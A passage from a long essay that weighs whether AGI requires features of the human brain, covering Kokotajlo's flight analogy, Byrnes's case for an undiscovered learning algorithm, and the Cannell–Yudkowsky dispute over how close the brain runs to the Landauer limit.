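Aeroplanes didn't need the energy efficiency of birds, which engineers in the 1890s had no hope of matching and a sceptic could have cited as a reason to doubt flight. They also didn't need to flap or take off from rough ground. Steering was necessary, but the Wrights solved it quickly. Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to solve such problems quickly too, because they can search through designs far more efficiently than evolution, rely on larger networks, and borrow from biology when that helps.

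Neuroscientists often describe how brains differ from neural networks without asking whether AI needs the missing features. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), Mac Shine of the University of Sydney discusses neuromodulators, chemicals that spread slowly through the brain and change how whole regions behave. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network," he says. He may be right, but that doesn't show that a network needs them. According to the article, it also takes five to eight layers of artificial neurons to match the complexity of one biological neuron. That is a reason to expect AI to need bigger networks, which engineers can build if they have the money.

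Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, goes further in the same article. He says that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a brain does and that biological detail would play a huge role in enabling it. He at least identifies what the detail is needed for, but models that reason through thousands of tokens already existed when he said this, and they have become much better since without neuromodulators or anything like them. Ramaswamy also warns that too much biological detail requires a lot of computing power, and he wants to find out which details are worth the extra computation.

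Kokotajlo asks only for arguments that a feature of the brain is probably necessary for AGI, and he thinks some arguments could meet that standard. A neuroscientist might fairly complain if he asked for proof, because nobody can prove that a feature is necessary for a machine that nobody has built.

### Repairing the argument from data

Kokotajlo's example is data efficiency. The bad version of the argument is that transformative AI is far off because people learn from far less data than AI systems do, and anyone who learned as slowly as an AI would be severely disabled. He replies that a bird as wasteful as an aeroplane would soon die, but aeroplanes work fine.

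Kokotajlo then sketches a better version, building on an argument by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In this version, AI would have to run companies, command armies or design new chips to transform the world. Automating call centres and lorry driving, where there are plenty of examples to learn from, wouldn't be enough. If AI needed much more experience than a person to learn the harder jobs, its skills would be out of date by the time it had them, or it would have made many expensive mistakes on the way.

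The second half of the argument is about why the problem would last. Researchers had been trying for decades to make AI learn from less data. Bigger networks do need fewer examples, but on the assumed trend, networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still need more than people do. Finding a better learning algorithm might take something like the many generations evolution took. There is also no reason why only a brain-sized network could learn efficiently, so if researchers have failed for decades with small networks, they shouldn't expect to succeed soon with large ones.

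Kokotajlo thinks this is a good argument but doesn't accept it. He made up its premises because they would persuade him if true, and some of them look false to him. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally good argument from energy efficiency or from steering, and that both would have been wrong.

Slow learning doesn't necessarily lead to stale skills, either. Thousands of copies of one AI can work at once and pool what they learn, so a system that needs a hundred times as many examples as a person doesn't have to take a hundred times as long. This helps most with work that comes in large quantities, like customer complaints or computer code, and much less with fighting wars. Experiments need to test whether people learn from less data because they have a better algorithm, and Kokotajlo's repair shows what would follow if they do.

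### Cheap fuel

One reader of *Brain Efficiency* accepted that the brain might be extremely efficient but objected that energy was the wrong measure of cost. Birds fly a long way per calorie, and AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* estimates that an albatross can carry several times as much weight over a given distance as a Boeing 747 on the same energy. But if petroleum is a much cheaper source of calories than a bird's food, an aeroplane can be cheaper to run even though it uses more energy. People who fly from New York to London are also paying to arrive by the evening, and no bird can get them there that fast. The reader added that Cannell's reasoning would have predicted slow progress in aviation, with engineers struggling for years to match a bird's efficiency, but aviation advanced quickly.

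The brain evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult. A graphics card at home can draw 200 watts and release the heat into the room at almost no cost. It is also fairly easy to add a second card to a computer, whereas a body cannot take a second brain, although companies and governments can put many brains to work on one task.

Cannell replied in 2022 with an estimate that a brain-scale agent would use about $2,000 of electricity and cooling a year. Renting the hardware, power included, would cost about $5,000 a year, or $20,000 with the chips that businesses use. At the higher price, he thought AGI would have little or no advantage over cheap manual labour and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers, until a rush for chips pushed the price up further.

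These figures mostly support the objection, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Cannell still expects energy to become a larger share in the long run, as chips get cheaper to make or stay useful for longer. He and Kokotajlo disagreed less than it had first seemed. They agreed that a machine a billion times less efficient than the brain would be hopeless, but that one a thousand times less efficient would not. The kilowatt machine Cannell had in mind is well within a factor of a thousand.

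A reply to the post *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* says that even if a machine used 10,000 times as much power as the brain, its electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. That is about right. Ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts is 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and $20 at 10 cents. On electricity costs alone, such a machine would be close to competitive with the lowest-paid human workers and far cheaper than a surgeon.

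Energy use still matters to people who run data centres. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) look for biological principles that could reduce AI's expense and environmental impact. If they find some, AI will be cheaper to run, but that wouldn't show that AGI needs those principles.

### A neuroscientist's version

Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, reaches a similar view from the history of AI. His January 2025 essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, lists what AI owes to the brain, starting with adjustable connections. The first networks to become good at recognising images copied part of their layout from the visual cortex. Even dropout, which switches off random units during training, resembles the way real synapses sometimes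 fail to pass on a signal.

Before transformers appeared in 2017, researchers expected speech and language to need recurrent networks, which carry their internal state forward from one moment to the next, much as a listener keeps the start of a sentence in mind while hearing the end. A transformer instead takes in a whole passage at once, with a label marking each word's position, so it can use the order of the words without tracking the passage of time. Buonomano points out that ChatGPT can't follow an instruction to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program.

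Dropping recurrence also made training easier. In a recurrent network, the error at the end of a sequence has to pass back through every earlier step, and it tends to shrink or grow too much along the way. Transformers avoid this by multiplying two sets of signals together, which Buonomano thinks would be difficult for neurons.

Transformers handle language without the brain's internal dynamics, which in 2012 would have looked like an excellent candidate for a feature that AI had to copy. But they still do the job that those dynamics perform. The Transmitter describes how they keep their working memory outside the network, by adding each new word to the input. So whether AI needs a feature depends a lot on how someone describes it. Language certainly required some way of using earlier words, but it didn't have to be recurrent connections.

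Buonomano expects AI and neuroscience to keep diverging, partly because digital computers can easily do mathematical operations that neurons can't. Transformers use so much energy that some researchers are returning to recurrent designs, but he notes that many of these aren't very biological either. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, expresses a similar view in Quanta Magazine, describing AI as a search for "new routes to intelligence".

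Buonomano was more guarded a few months later in *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics*, an interview with Middlebrooks (2025). He called himself agnostic about whether AI needs neuroscience and said that maybe it does, to reach the next level. He was impressed by how far AI had already come without something as basic to the brain as continuous time. This is good evidence that engineers can do without some central features of the brain, but it can't show that they could do without all of them.

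### Fusion, birds and blimps

Flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo chose it. He wanted someone to study many attempts to build things that have a natural counterpart, and measured comparisons across many designs would be stronger evidence than a single success. One reader offered nuclear fusion as a case with the opposite lesson. The Sun shows that fusion works, and a Shorty of the 1950s could have said that engineers only needed higher temperatures, higher pressures and stronger magnets. Decades later, no fusion plant supplies a city. But the Sun produces little power per cubic metre, so a fusion plant has to do far better than the Sun does. The Sun also didn't evolve, so it can't show how evolution designs things.

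A stronger objection is that flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. Flight may therefore be an easier problem, in which case the time people took to solve it is a poor guide to AI. But the likelihood argument doesn't depend on how quickly people built aeroplanes, or on whether they built them at all.

Other critics point out that the first aircraft designers did study birds, and the Wrights spent a long time watching them. Kokotajlo can accept this, since he lists inspiration from biology among the reasons engineers might find a missing feature quickly. The objection counts against the bolder claim that AI researchers can safely ignore the brain, which his essay doesn't make.

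Another version of the analogy compares hand-written programs, such as the chess programs of the 1990s, to airships, which flew without wings about fifty years before aeroplanes. It compares neural networks to aeroplanes, which have no feathers and don't flap but, like birds, are held up by the shape of their wings. Someone who dismissed birds entirely would have kept building bigger airships. Artificial neural networks may likewise share the brain's most important feature, and on this view engineers should stay fairly close to the brain.

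In both versions of the analogy, some of the brain's features are like wings, which are necessary for flight, and others are like feathers, which are not. The versions differ in which features they bring to mind, and the analogy can't show whether continual learning, for instance, is a wing or a feather. The Wrights could at least test a wing in a wind tunnel without a complete theory of flight.

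The two conditions also apply to people who think that a feature doesn't matter. In the worked example, the forecaster began with a 60 percent chance that AI needs machinery as intricate as the brain's, and she finished with 61. Kokotajlo's argument removed a reason for raising that number much further, but it was no reason to lower it. He doesn't claim to have settled how much "special sauce" (ingredients beyond size and training time) AI needs, and he calls this the biggest source of uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. An engineer in 1895 would have been right to say that aeroplanes didn't need to flap their wings, but wrong to dismiss steering as just another thing that birds do, because an aeroplane without it would have crashed.

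## The case that AGI needs particular algorithms found in the brain

Steven Byrnes, who argued with Cannell over serial algorithms, expects AGI to run a learning algorithm that every human brain uses but nobody has worked out. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks that large language models (LLMs) don't have it. He made the case in an essay in June 2025 and again in a revised introductory series, which he summarises in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026).

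Byrnes thinks the brain runs an undiscovered version of model-based reinforcement learning, though he can't describe the algorithm in detail. In this type of learning, a learner builds a model of the world and uses it to plan or practise. A chess player does something like this when she imagines a move and the likely reply. The learner also needs a reward function, which scores outcomes as good or bad. In people, it scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

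His argument has five premises:

1. People do things that no AI can do. Some have founded companies and built them up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, and societies have invented language and science from nothing.
2. The genome is too small to describe a very complicated algorithm.
3. The cortex has roughly the same structure throughout, and it starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience.
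4. A single brain design produced farming, science and rockets, although it evolved among people who lived by hunting and gathering.
5. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of the cortex, and none of them has led to a program that can do what a cortex does.

Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm, far more powerful than today's, is waiting for someone to find it.

### What people can do without help

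Only the claim about human abilities compares people with AI, so the argument depends heavily on it. In January 2026 Byrnes judged that LLMs were "comically short" of being able to found a company and run it for years by themselves. If people were like LLMs, he wrote, they would need angels to step in, hand out tasks and keep the project on track. One reader pointed out that most employees have a manager who does this. But managers are people too, so the company as a whole still doesn't need that kind of outside help.

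Even if the gap is real, it could have several causes. An AI might fail at running a company because its learning algorithm is poor, because its developers stop its learning after training, or because it has read a lot about companies but has had very little practice running one.

Byrnes's other example is language. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils created a sign language with its own grammar, which no adult had taught them. He says an LLM that had never seen any language would not invent one. In response, a reader cited a 2017 experiment in which Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simulated agents to cooperate on simple tasks. The agents started without a language and developed a small code, combining symbols to name actions, places and one another. They weren't LLMs, and their code was far cruder than Nicaraguan Sign Language, but they learned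 it with ordinary deep learning.

### How much fits in the genome

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Cannell estimated that the brain's synapses store 10¹⁵ bits, more than 150,000 times as much. DNA therefore can't list the strength of every connection and can only hold rules for growing the brain and changing connections later.

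The limit is still loose. The code that defines and trains a small transformer takes up less than a megabyte, so a learning algorithm could be hundreds of times longer and still fit in the genome. Byrnes narrows the limit by pointing out that the same DNA also has to describe the rest of the body, including hair follicles. In an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone adds that people share many genes with yeast, because much of the genome is needed just to keep cells alive.

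Byrnes also notes how little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, which suggests that a short list of changes turned an ape's brain into a human one. But what the two species share could still be complex, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to build it. So the size of the genome is good evidence that people learn most of what they know, but weak evidence that the learning algorithm is simple enough for a small team to discover.

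### Whether the cortex learns from scratch

Byrnes counts about 100 million repeating units in the cortex, each with roughly six layers that have their own cell types and connections. If one design handles sight, speech and planning, a single algorithm may be enough for all three. Ferrets that learned to see with brain tissue normally used for hearing are good evidence for this.

He gives more reasons in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, including evidence from newborns and a process called pattern separation, which scatters incoming signals across many cells partly at random. If chance decides which cell carries a signal, evolution can't have built the meaning of each signal into the next set of cells, so those cells have to learn it.

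Byrnes distinguishes learning from mere change. A video game constantly updates a player's health, but it isn't learning anything. Evidence that the brain changes throughout life therefore doesn't prove that the cortex began as a blank slate.

Experts disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. By Byrnes's account, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepts the idea, while most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject it because they think evolution built specialised mental modules. In *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012) treated two ideas close to Byrnes's as open to dispute: that the cortex's regular structure implies a single algorithm, and that the ease of scaling up the cortex explains how people differ mentally from other primates.

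Tissue with a regular structure can run more than one algorithm. A graphics chip contains thousands of nearly identical arithmetic units, and it can draw a video game or forecast the weather. The cortex might likewise be general-purpose tissue that runs several quite different algorithms, in which case researchers would have more than one to discover.

### From the savannah to rockets

Byrnes's best evidence that the brain's algorithm is general is that people can build rockets. Nobody on the savannah needed to build one, so evolution can't have given people an instinct for it. Farming is a weaker example because it extended skills people already had. One reader cited the political scientist James C. Scott, who described how hunter-gatherers burned land to attract game and encouraged the plants they wanted to eat.

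People with brains much like ours also lived for perhaps 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Besides the algorithm, they needed large populations and ways to pass on what each generation had learned. Another reader objected that a brain is useless for science without years of upbringing, and said he knew of no brilliant people who had been feral children. Byrnes accepted that a programmer would have to supply a training environment but didn't expect this to be hard. He guessed that simulated blocks to stack and free access to the internet, "especially YouTube", would probably be enough.

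The failure of theories of the cortex shows that neuroscientists don't know its algorithm, not that AI lacks it. Byrnes reasons that a complete theory could be turned into a simulation with human abilities, and he is right that the existing simulations are toys. But AI researchers may already have much of the algorithm without anyone having recognised it in the brain's wiring.

### Existence, sufficiency and necessity

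The argument makes a very strong case that some algorithm for general intelligence exists, since people run one. Such an algorithm would also be sufficient for AGI. Byrnes makes this true by definition by using "brain-like" to describe algorithms that can do everything people and their societies can do.

None of the five premises shows that the algorithm is necessary. To show that, Byrnes would have to establish that LLMs will never reach superintelligence. He believes this is true however much developers add to them, but he said in the 2025 essay that he wouldn't argue for it. He would also have to rule out every other design. As a reader of the essay objected, brain-like AI is only one of many possible successors to LLMs.

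Byrnes expects brain-like superintelligence in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could take more or less time and ends with "Shrug". This is quite different from the conclusion Kokotajlo criticised, that AGI must be far away because the brain is mysterious. If the missing piece is simple, someone could find it at any time.

His view also doesn't require the brain to be near-optimal. He thinks an AI running the brain's algorithm could easily outdo people by having more neurons, thinking faster, caring more about ideas than gossip, and merging what its copies had learned. He considers energy efficiency almost irrelevant because electricity costs so little compared with wages, and he expects the world to run out of chips long before it runs out of electricity to power them.

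Cannell largely agreed about costs but thought energy mattered a great deal for robots, which have to carry their power supply. He also calculated that if each AGI drew 20 kilowatts, all the power the world produced in 2023 could run only about 250 million of them. That limits the number of AGIs, but it doesn't affect whether the first one needs the brain's algorithm.

### The part Byrnes won't publish

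Byrnes and Cannell agree that the cortex and the regions that work closely with it form a general learning system, but Byrnes thinks it does something fundamentally different from deep learning, while Cannell doesn't. Byrnes said in 2023 that he wouldn't explain why, because the explanation could help people build dangerous AI, and he added that readers obviously had no reason to believe him.

His silence is reasonable if he is right. He thinks the algorithm would need so little computing that tens of thousands of groups could build a superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to make one safe. But he would stay silent as long as he found his private reasons convincing, even if they were subtly mistaken, so his silence is almost no evidence that they are good. His being persuaded is some evidence, since he is careful and has studied the subject for years. However, critics can't look for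 errors in an argument they haven't seen, so the lack of a refutation doesn't support it.

### The cortex or the regions beneath it

Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work at Google DeepMind, builds on Byrnes's account of the brain but thinks the missing piece is in the training signals instead. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he says that AI has largely mastered network architectures and learning rules, while training signals remain "deeply underexplored". An LLM is first trained on a simple signal, how well it predicts the next token. Marblestone thinks evolution produced many signals, aimed at different parts of the brain and switched on at different ages. This could explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

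Both men divide the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions. The steering subsystem supplies innate reflexes and rewards, and consists mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie deeper and lower. It is a puzzle how innate rewards could lead people to feel ashamed when they say something foolish on a podcast, since podcasts and scientific reputations didn't exist when those rewards evolved.

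Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Suppose a simple inborn rule in the brainstem makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards her. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the flinch from the activity in her cortex just beforehand, which often includes the concept of a spider. Later, hearing that there is a spider on her back is enough to trigger the reaction, even though the brainstem can't process language. Pictures of spiders and dark cellars can come to frighten her in the same way.

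This would also explain how a small genome could guide so much learning. Patel suggests that a reward function might be a single line of code, so a thousand would take up very little room. Some biological evidence supports this too. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types. Marblestone thinks that inborn wiring needs many special cell types so that the right cells can recognise each other, whereas a learning system can repeat the same few. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind trains a different compartment of the fly's learning centre.

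The cell types are good evidence that evolution put a lot of detail into the lower regions, but not that AGI needs that detail. Much of it may be for things like tasting salt. Marblestone told Patel that LLMs had learned language without the eye contact and social instincts that help children learn it, and that he wasn't strongly claiming that LLMs couldn't reach AGI. He thinks a powerful planner might need only a few drives, such as curiosity. His main reason for studying the steering subsystem is to learn how to make AI care about people.

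A reader of Byrnes's essay who had modelled some of the regions beneath the cortex thought that the cortex and transformers do roughly the same type of thing. He thought the big gap between LLMs and the brain comes from LLMs having nothing like those lower regions. If so, AGI might be an LLM with some extra parts attached. That would weaken Byrnes's forecast of a sudden jump, because developers could add the parts one by one and watch the system improve.

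### Columns, instincts and world models

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the research company Numenta, takes almost the opposite view to Marblestone. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that intelligence comes from thousands of cortical columns, small patches of cortex that each learn complete models of objects. A column stores what it senses in a reference frame, which works like a map attached to the object. As a finger moves over a cup, the columns that receive its input record where the rim and handle are, and they vote with columns sensing other parts of the cup to identify the object. Hawkins thinks the same machinery handles abstract ideas, and that a machine can do without the drives of the older brain regions.

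Byrnes would reply that a cortex with no rewards has no goal. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by planning inside a model it had built itself. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever. The example shows that a planner needs a goal, but a programmer could supply one without copying anything from the hypothalamus.

The sharpest disagreement comes from Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who argues that animals rely mainly on innate structure and that their learning is no better than machine learning. He told the laboratory that people learn language easily because they are born with circuits ready for it. If he is right, the cortex may have no superior learning algorithm, and AI should copy the wiring animals are born with.

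Zador also starts from the size of the genome, which he calls a bottleneck because DNA has to compress the brain's wiring diagram into a much smaller set of rules. A few rules can specify a lot of wiring. For example, one rule could connect every cell of one type to its nearest neighbours of another type. Zador infers that the rules encode useful abilities, whereas Byrnes infers that they mostly set up a system that learns. The genome's size is compatible with both views.

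Examples of instinct don't settle the question either. Byrnes accepts that animals are born with skills, but he attributes them to the steering subsystem, which has its own simple visual system for detecting faces and threats. To refute him, Zador would need examples of inborn skills that come from the cortex itself. An AI with enough data can also learn from scratch what an animal inherits, as LLMs learned language without inborn circuits for it.

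Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the missing piece is a world model that predicts events in abstract terms. For a falling glass, it would predict that the glass breaks but not where each splinter lands. His 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, combines a world model with a planner, a fixed set of built-in costs and a part that learns to predict those costs. This is very close to Byrnes's picture of the brain, and Asterisk notes the overlap. However, LeCun would train his design with backpropagation, so it needs a new arrangement of parts but not a new learning rule.

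Marblestone suggests a related idea, which he calls omnidirectional inference. An LLM predicts the next word from the words before it, while a patch of cortex might be able to predict any of its inputs from any of the others, such as a sight from a sound. Patel asked why engineers couldn't get this by training a network to fill in every kind of gap in its input. Marblestone said that might be the way to do it, though he thought the brain might be more flexible about which gaps it can fill.

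Each of the five researchers has identified a feature that could be useful, but they can't all be right about what is essential, because Hawkins leaves out what Marblestone emphasises and Zador doubts the superior learning that Byrnes wants to find. The brain's importance would support each feature about equally, so choosing between them requires evidence about how a machine performs without each one.

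### Whether deep learning has already found it

Cannell agrees with much of Byrnes's picture. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he proposed that nearly all mental algorithms are learned, apart from the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. But he thinks deep learning already has all the tools needed to build such circuits, and that how well people use them is what matters now. Even so, he told Byrnes that he expected some approaches to outdo the methods behind GPT models, and that there was more to learn from the brain.

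Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, has written that machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. Marblestone gives some evidence for this. Networks trained to recognise photographs predict activity in the visual system better than other neuroscience models do. Marblestone also thinks the cortex may run a crude version of backpropagation. But two systems trained on similar images may develop similar representations even if they learn in very different ways, so the networks' success at predicting brain activity is weaker evidence about the cortex's learning rule than about the representations it produces.

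Another objection is that Byrnes infers a simple core from an organ that is messier than any LLM. Neurons contain elaborate chemistry, and the cortex has many cell types. Marblestone partly answers this by pointing out that a cell may have to send a signal to its nucleus, make new proteins and ship them back to adjust a connection, whereas a computer just changes a number. Much of the mess could therefore be the machinery biology needs to do something simple. But he knows of exceptions, such as cells in the cerebellum that seem to store a time delay inside the cell body. Researchers can't tell how much of the mess matters to the algorithm until they know what the algorithm is.

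Another reader noted that a description of backpropagation or a transformer fits on a page. Byrnes's core could be that short and still be no simpler than deep learning, so he needs separate evidence that it is more powerful.

### Why nobody has found it

If a much better learning algorithm existed, somebody would probably have found it by now, because it would be so profitable. Byrnes concedes that large breakthroughs seldom go unnoticed in profitable fields, though he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Suitcase wheels show that people can overlook an easy idea, but AI companies have searched far harder for better learning algorithms than luggage makers did for better suitcases.

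One could also object that someone would have a worse but already useful version of the algorithm before anyone had the full one, and investors would notice. Byrnes replies that a half-working version would be useless, because LLMs would do the same jobs better and more cheaply. He compares the development of brain-like AI to that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of a game and played against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it superhuman took little more. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI would need at most 30 person-years of research to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence.

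That reply works only if early versions are bad at everything people would pay for. AlphaZero was never useful outside board games, but a brain-like learner might control robots well long before it could write an essay. Byrnes grants that it might make money that way, but he expects most people would still see it as a niche technique.

He also compared the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He wrote that the failure of a million-dollar prize to produce a proof didn't show that no proof existed or that the proof had to be complicated. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis. His point now looks slightly stronger, since a proof existed throughout the 167 years in which people failed to find one.

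The proof is no evidence that the brain contains a simple core, though. Mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove and could check any attempt. Nobody can say exactly what the cortex computes, and the only full test of a proposed algorithm is to build it and see whether it becomes generally intelligent.

The proof is stronger evidence against Byrnes's view of existing AI. He wrote that the power of LLMs comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge, and he expected them to help find the next method only as a search engine would. AI that helped solve a problem open since 1859 has passed that limit in mathematics. Byrnes could answer that a computer can check a proof automatically, while nothing comparable exists for founding a company. That distinction is fair, but it narrows his claim. If a better learning algorithm exists,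 AI may also find it sooner than people would alone, and an AI that can do that may not need the algorithm to become an AGI.

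## Whether physics puts the brain near a limit

Cannell's case for a slow takeoff depends on the brain's operations using close to the least energy possible, but Byrnes's case for an undiscovered algorithm would hold even if the brain wasted nearly all its energy. Yudkowsky and Cannell appealed to the same law of physics but disagree about how much the brain wastes. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that it uses about half a million times more energy than it has to, while Cannell thinks the factor is about ten.

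### What it costs to erase a bit

A memory cell holds a 0 or a 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states merge into one. But the laws of physics never merge two states at the scale of atoms, so the difference between them must remain somewhere outside the cell. It ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms, as heat.

Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum amount of heat in 1961. Erasing a bit halves the number of states the cell could be in, which lowers its entropy (a measure of how many states are possible) by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. At temperature T, the price of erasing one bit is therefore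 at least

E = kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. The brain sheds heat through the blood and skull, so the relevant temperature is 310 kelvin, and the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. That is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where one eV is the energy an electron gains by crossing a potential difference of one volt.

This minimum applies only to erasure. Swapping every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 loses no information, because a second swap restores the original. Adding two numbers also loses no information if the machine keeps one of them, because it can subtract that number from the sum to recover the other.

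Erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so on 20 watts the brain could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Its synapses pass on roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals per second, which leaves enough energy for 7 million to 70 million erasures per signal. If each signal needed only one erasure, the brain would be using millions of times more energy than the physical minimum.

### Carlsmith's ceiling

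In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) uses the Landauer limit to suggest a ceiling on how much computing would be enough to match the brain. When an ordinary computer multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result, it erases at least 8 bits. A machine with the brain's power and temperature could therefore do at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. Real digital multipliers also erase bits along the way. One efficient design erases about 512 for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the ceiling to about 10¹⁹ operations per second.

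But the brain doesn't have to work like a digital multiplier. Carlsmith compares the problem to replacing an old bridge. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of mortar, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build another one, as long as the old bridge is made of brick. If it is made of steel, we can't use its mortar to work out how many bricks the replacement needs. Likewise, the brain could do a lot of useful work for each bit it erases, and a digital computer might need many more operations than the ceiling allows to do the same work.

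Most of the experts who discussed the question with Carlsmith doubted that the brain is near a physical limit. His full report for Open Philanthropy gives some of their reasons. A single spike in the cortex gives off 10 billion to 100 billion times kT. One molecule of ATP, which fuels cells, releases about 25 kT, and the researcher Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten of these molecules to do the work of one arithmetic operation. At 20 watts, the brain can use about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules a second, so on Christiano's assumption it does the work of fewer than 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

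Riedel accepted the ceiling but thought it very unlikely that the brain comes anywhere near the Landauer limit. He pointed out that biological systems sometimes use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Carlsmith's best estimates are also far below the ceiling. His method can't show that the brain is efficient, because a very wasteful brain would have the same ceiling.

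### Yudkowsky's half a million

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, which Cannell rounds to six orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky allowed that evolution sometimes gets close to a physical limit, as with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be nearly 100 percent efficient. But that enzyme is more than 1.5 billion years old, and almost all life depends on it, while brains are much newer. After each spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane along every stretch of its axon and dendrites, the branches that receive signals.

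Yudkowsky returned to this in the comments under Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023). A synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike and then has to take them back up. He couldn't see how anything that works this way could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit.

Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it also multiplies the signal by its connection strength and adjusts that strength as it learns. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why the job needed 10,000 molecules.

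### How Cannell gets to a factor of ten

Cannell's explanation in *Brain Efficiency* starts with the errors caused by heat, which constantly jostles anything that stores a bit. By his figures, a switch that uses only 0.02 eV gives the wrong result 49 percent of the time, which makes it useless. At 0.1 eV, it is wrong about 1 percent of the time. A chip switches so many times per second that it needs a far lower error rate, so Cannell allows about 1 eV for a reliable bit, or 50 times the Landauer limit.

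Cannell next considers the multiplication. A synapse works in analog, which means it represents a number by a physical amount, here the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. If a signal uses N particles, the count typically varies by chance by about √N, so the synapse can distinguish only about √N levels. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, so it needs about 256², or 65,000, particles. He rounds this to 100,000 and notes that about as many ions enter the receiving neuron when a real synapse passes on a signal.

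At the low voltages the brain uses, this comes to roughly 6,000 eV per multiplication, or 300,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit. That multiple accounts for most of Yudkowsky's factor of half a million. For the whole brain, the multiplications need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

Cannell then adds the energy used by wires. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next using 0.1 to 1 eV per tile. A millimetre of wire has a million tiles, so moving one bit that far takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule, or fJ, is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Wires on real chips use about that much. He estimates that the brain's wiring needs another 0.1 to 1 watt.

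The two parts add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times as much, so even on his own assumptions the factor could be well above ten.

The result also depends heavily on the 8-bit figure. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at about 5 bits, and he uses 5 bits when he estimates how much the brain can store. Five bits is 32 levels, which takes about 1,000 particles, 64 times fewer than 8 bits requires. He replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy, because each extra bit multiplies a synapse's energy use several times. That is a fair point, but the total then depends on how many synapses are that precise.

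### Getting the energy back

The most direct reply was *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a forum user called DaemonicSigil, who accepted that a reliable bit may need 1 eV to hold it in place but denied that a machine has to lose all of that energy. A tall energy barrier stops a bit from flipping by accident, but a machine could lower the barrier before erasing the bit and recover most of the energy, giving off only the 0.02 eV that Landauer's law requires. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, had made the same point in a paper that Cannell cited.

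DaemonicSigil also objected that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog. A digital machine that multiplied two 8-bit numbers and then discarded both would erase 16 bits. At 0.02 eV per bit, that would take 0.32 eV, and the true minimum is even lower. Cannell's figure of 6,000 eV is almost 20,000 times as large as 0.32 eV.

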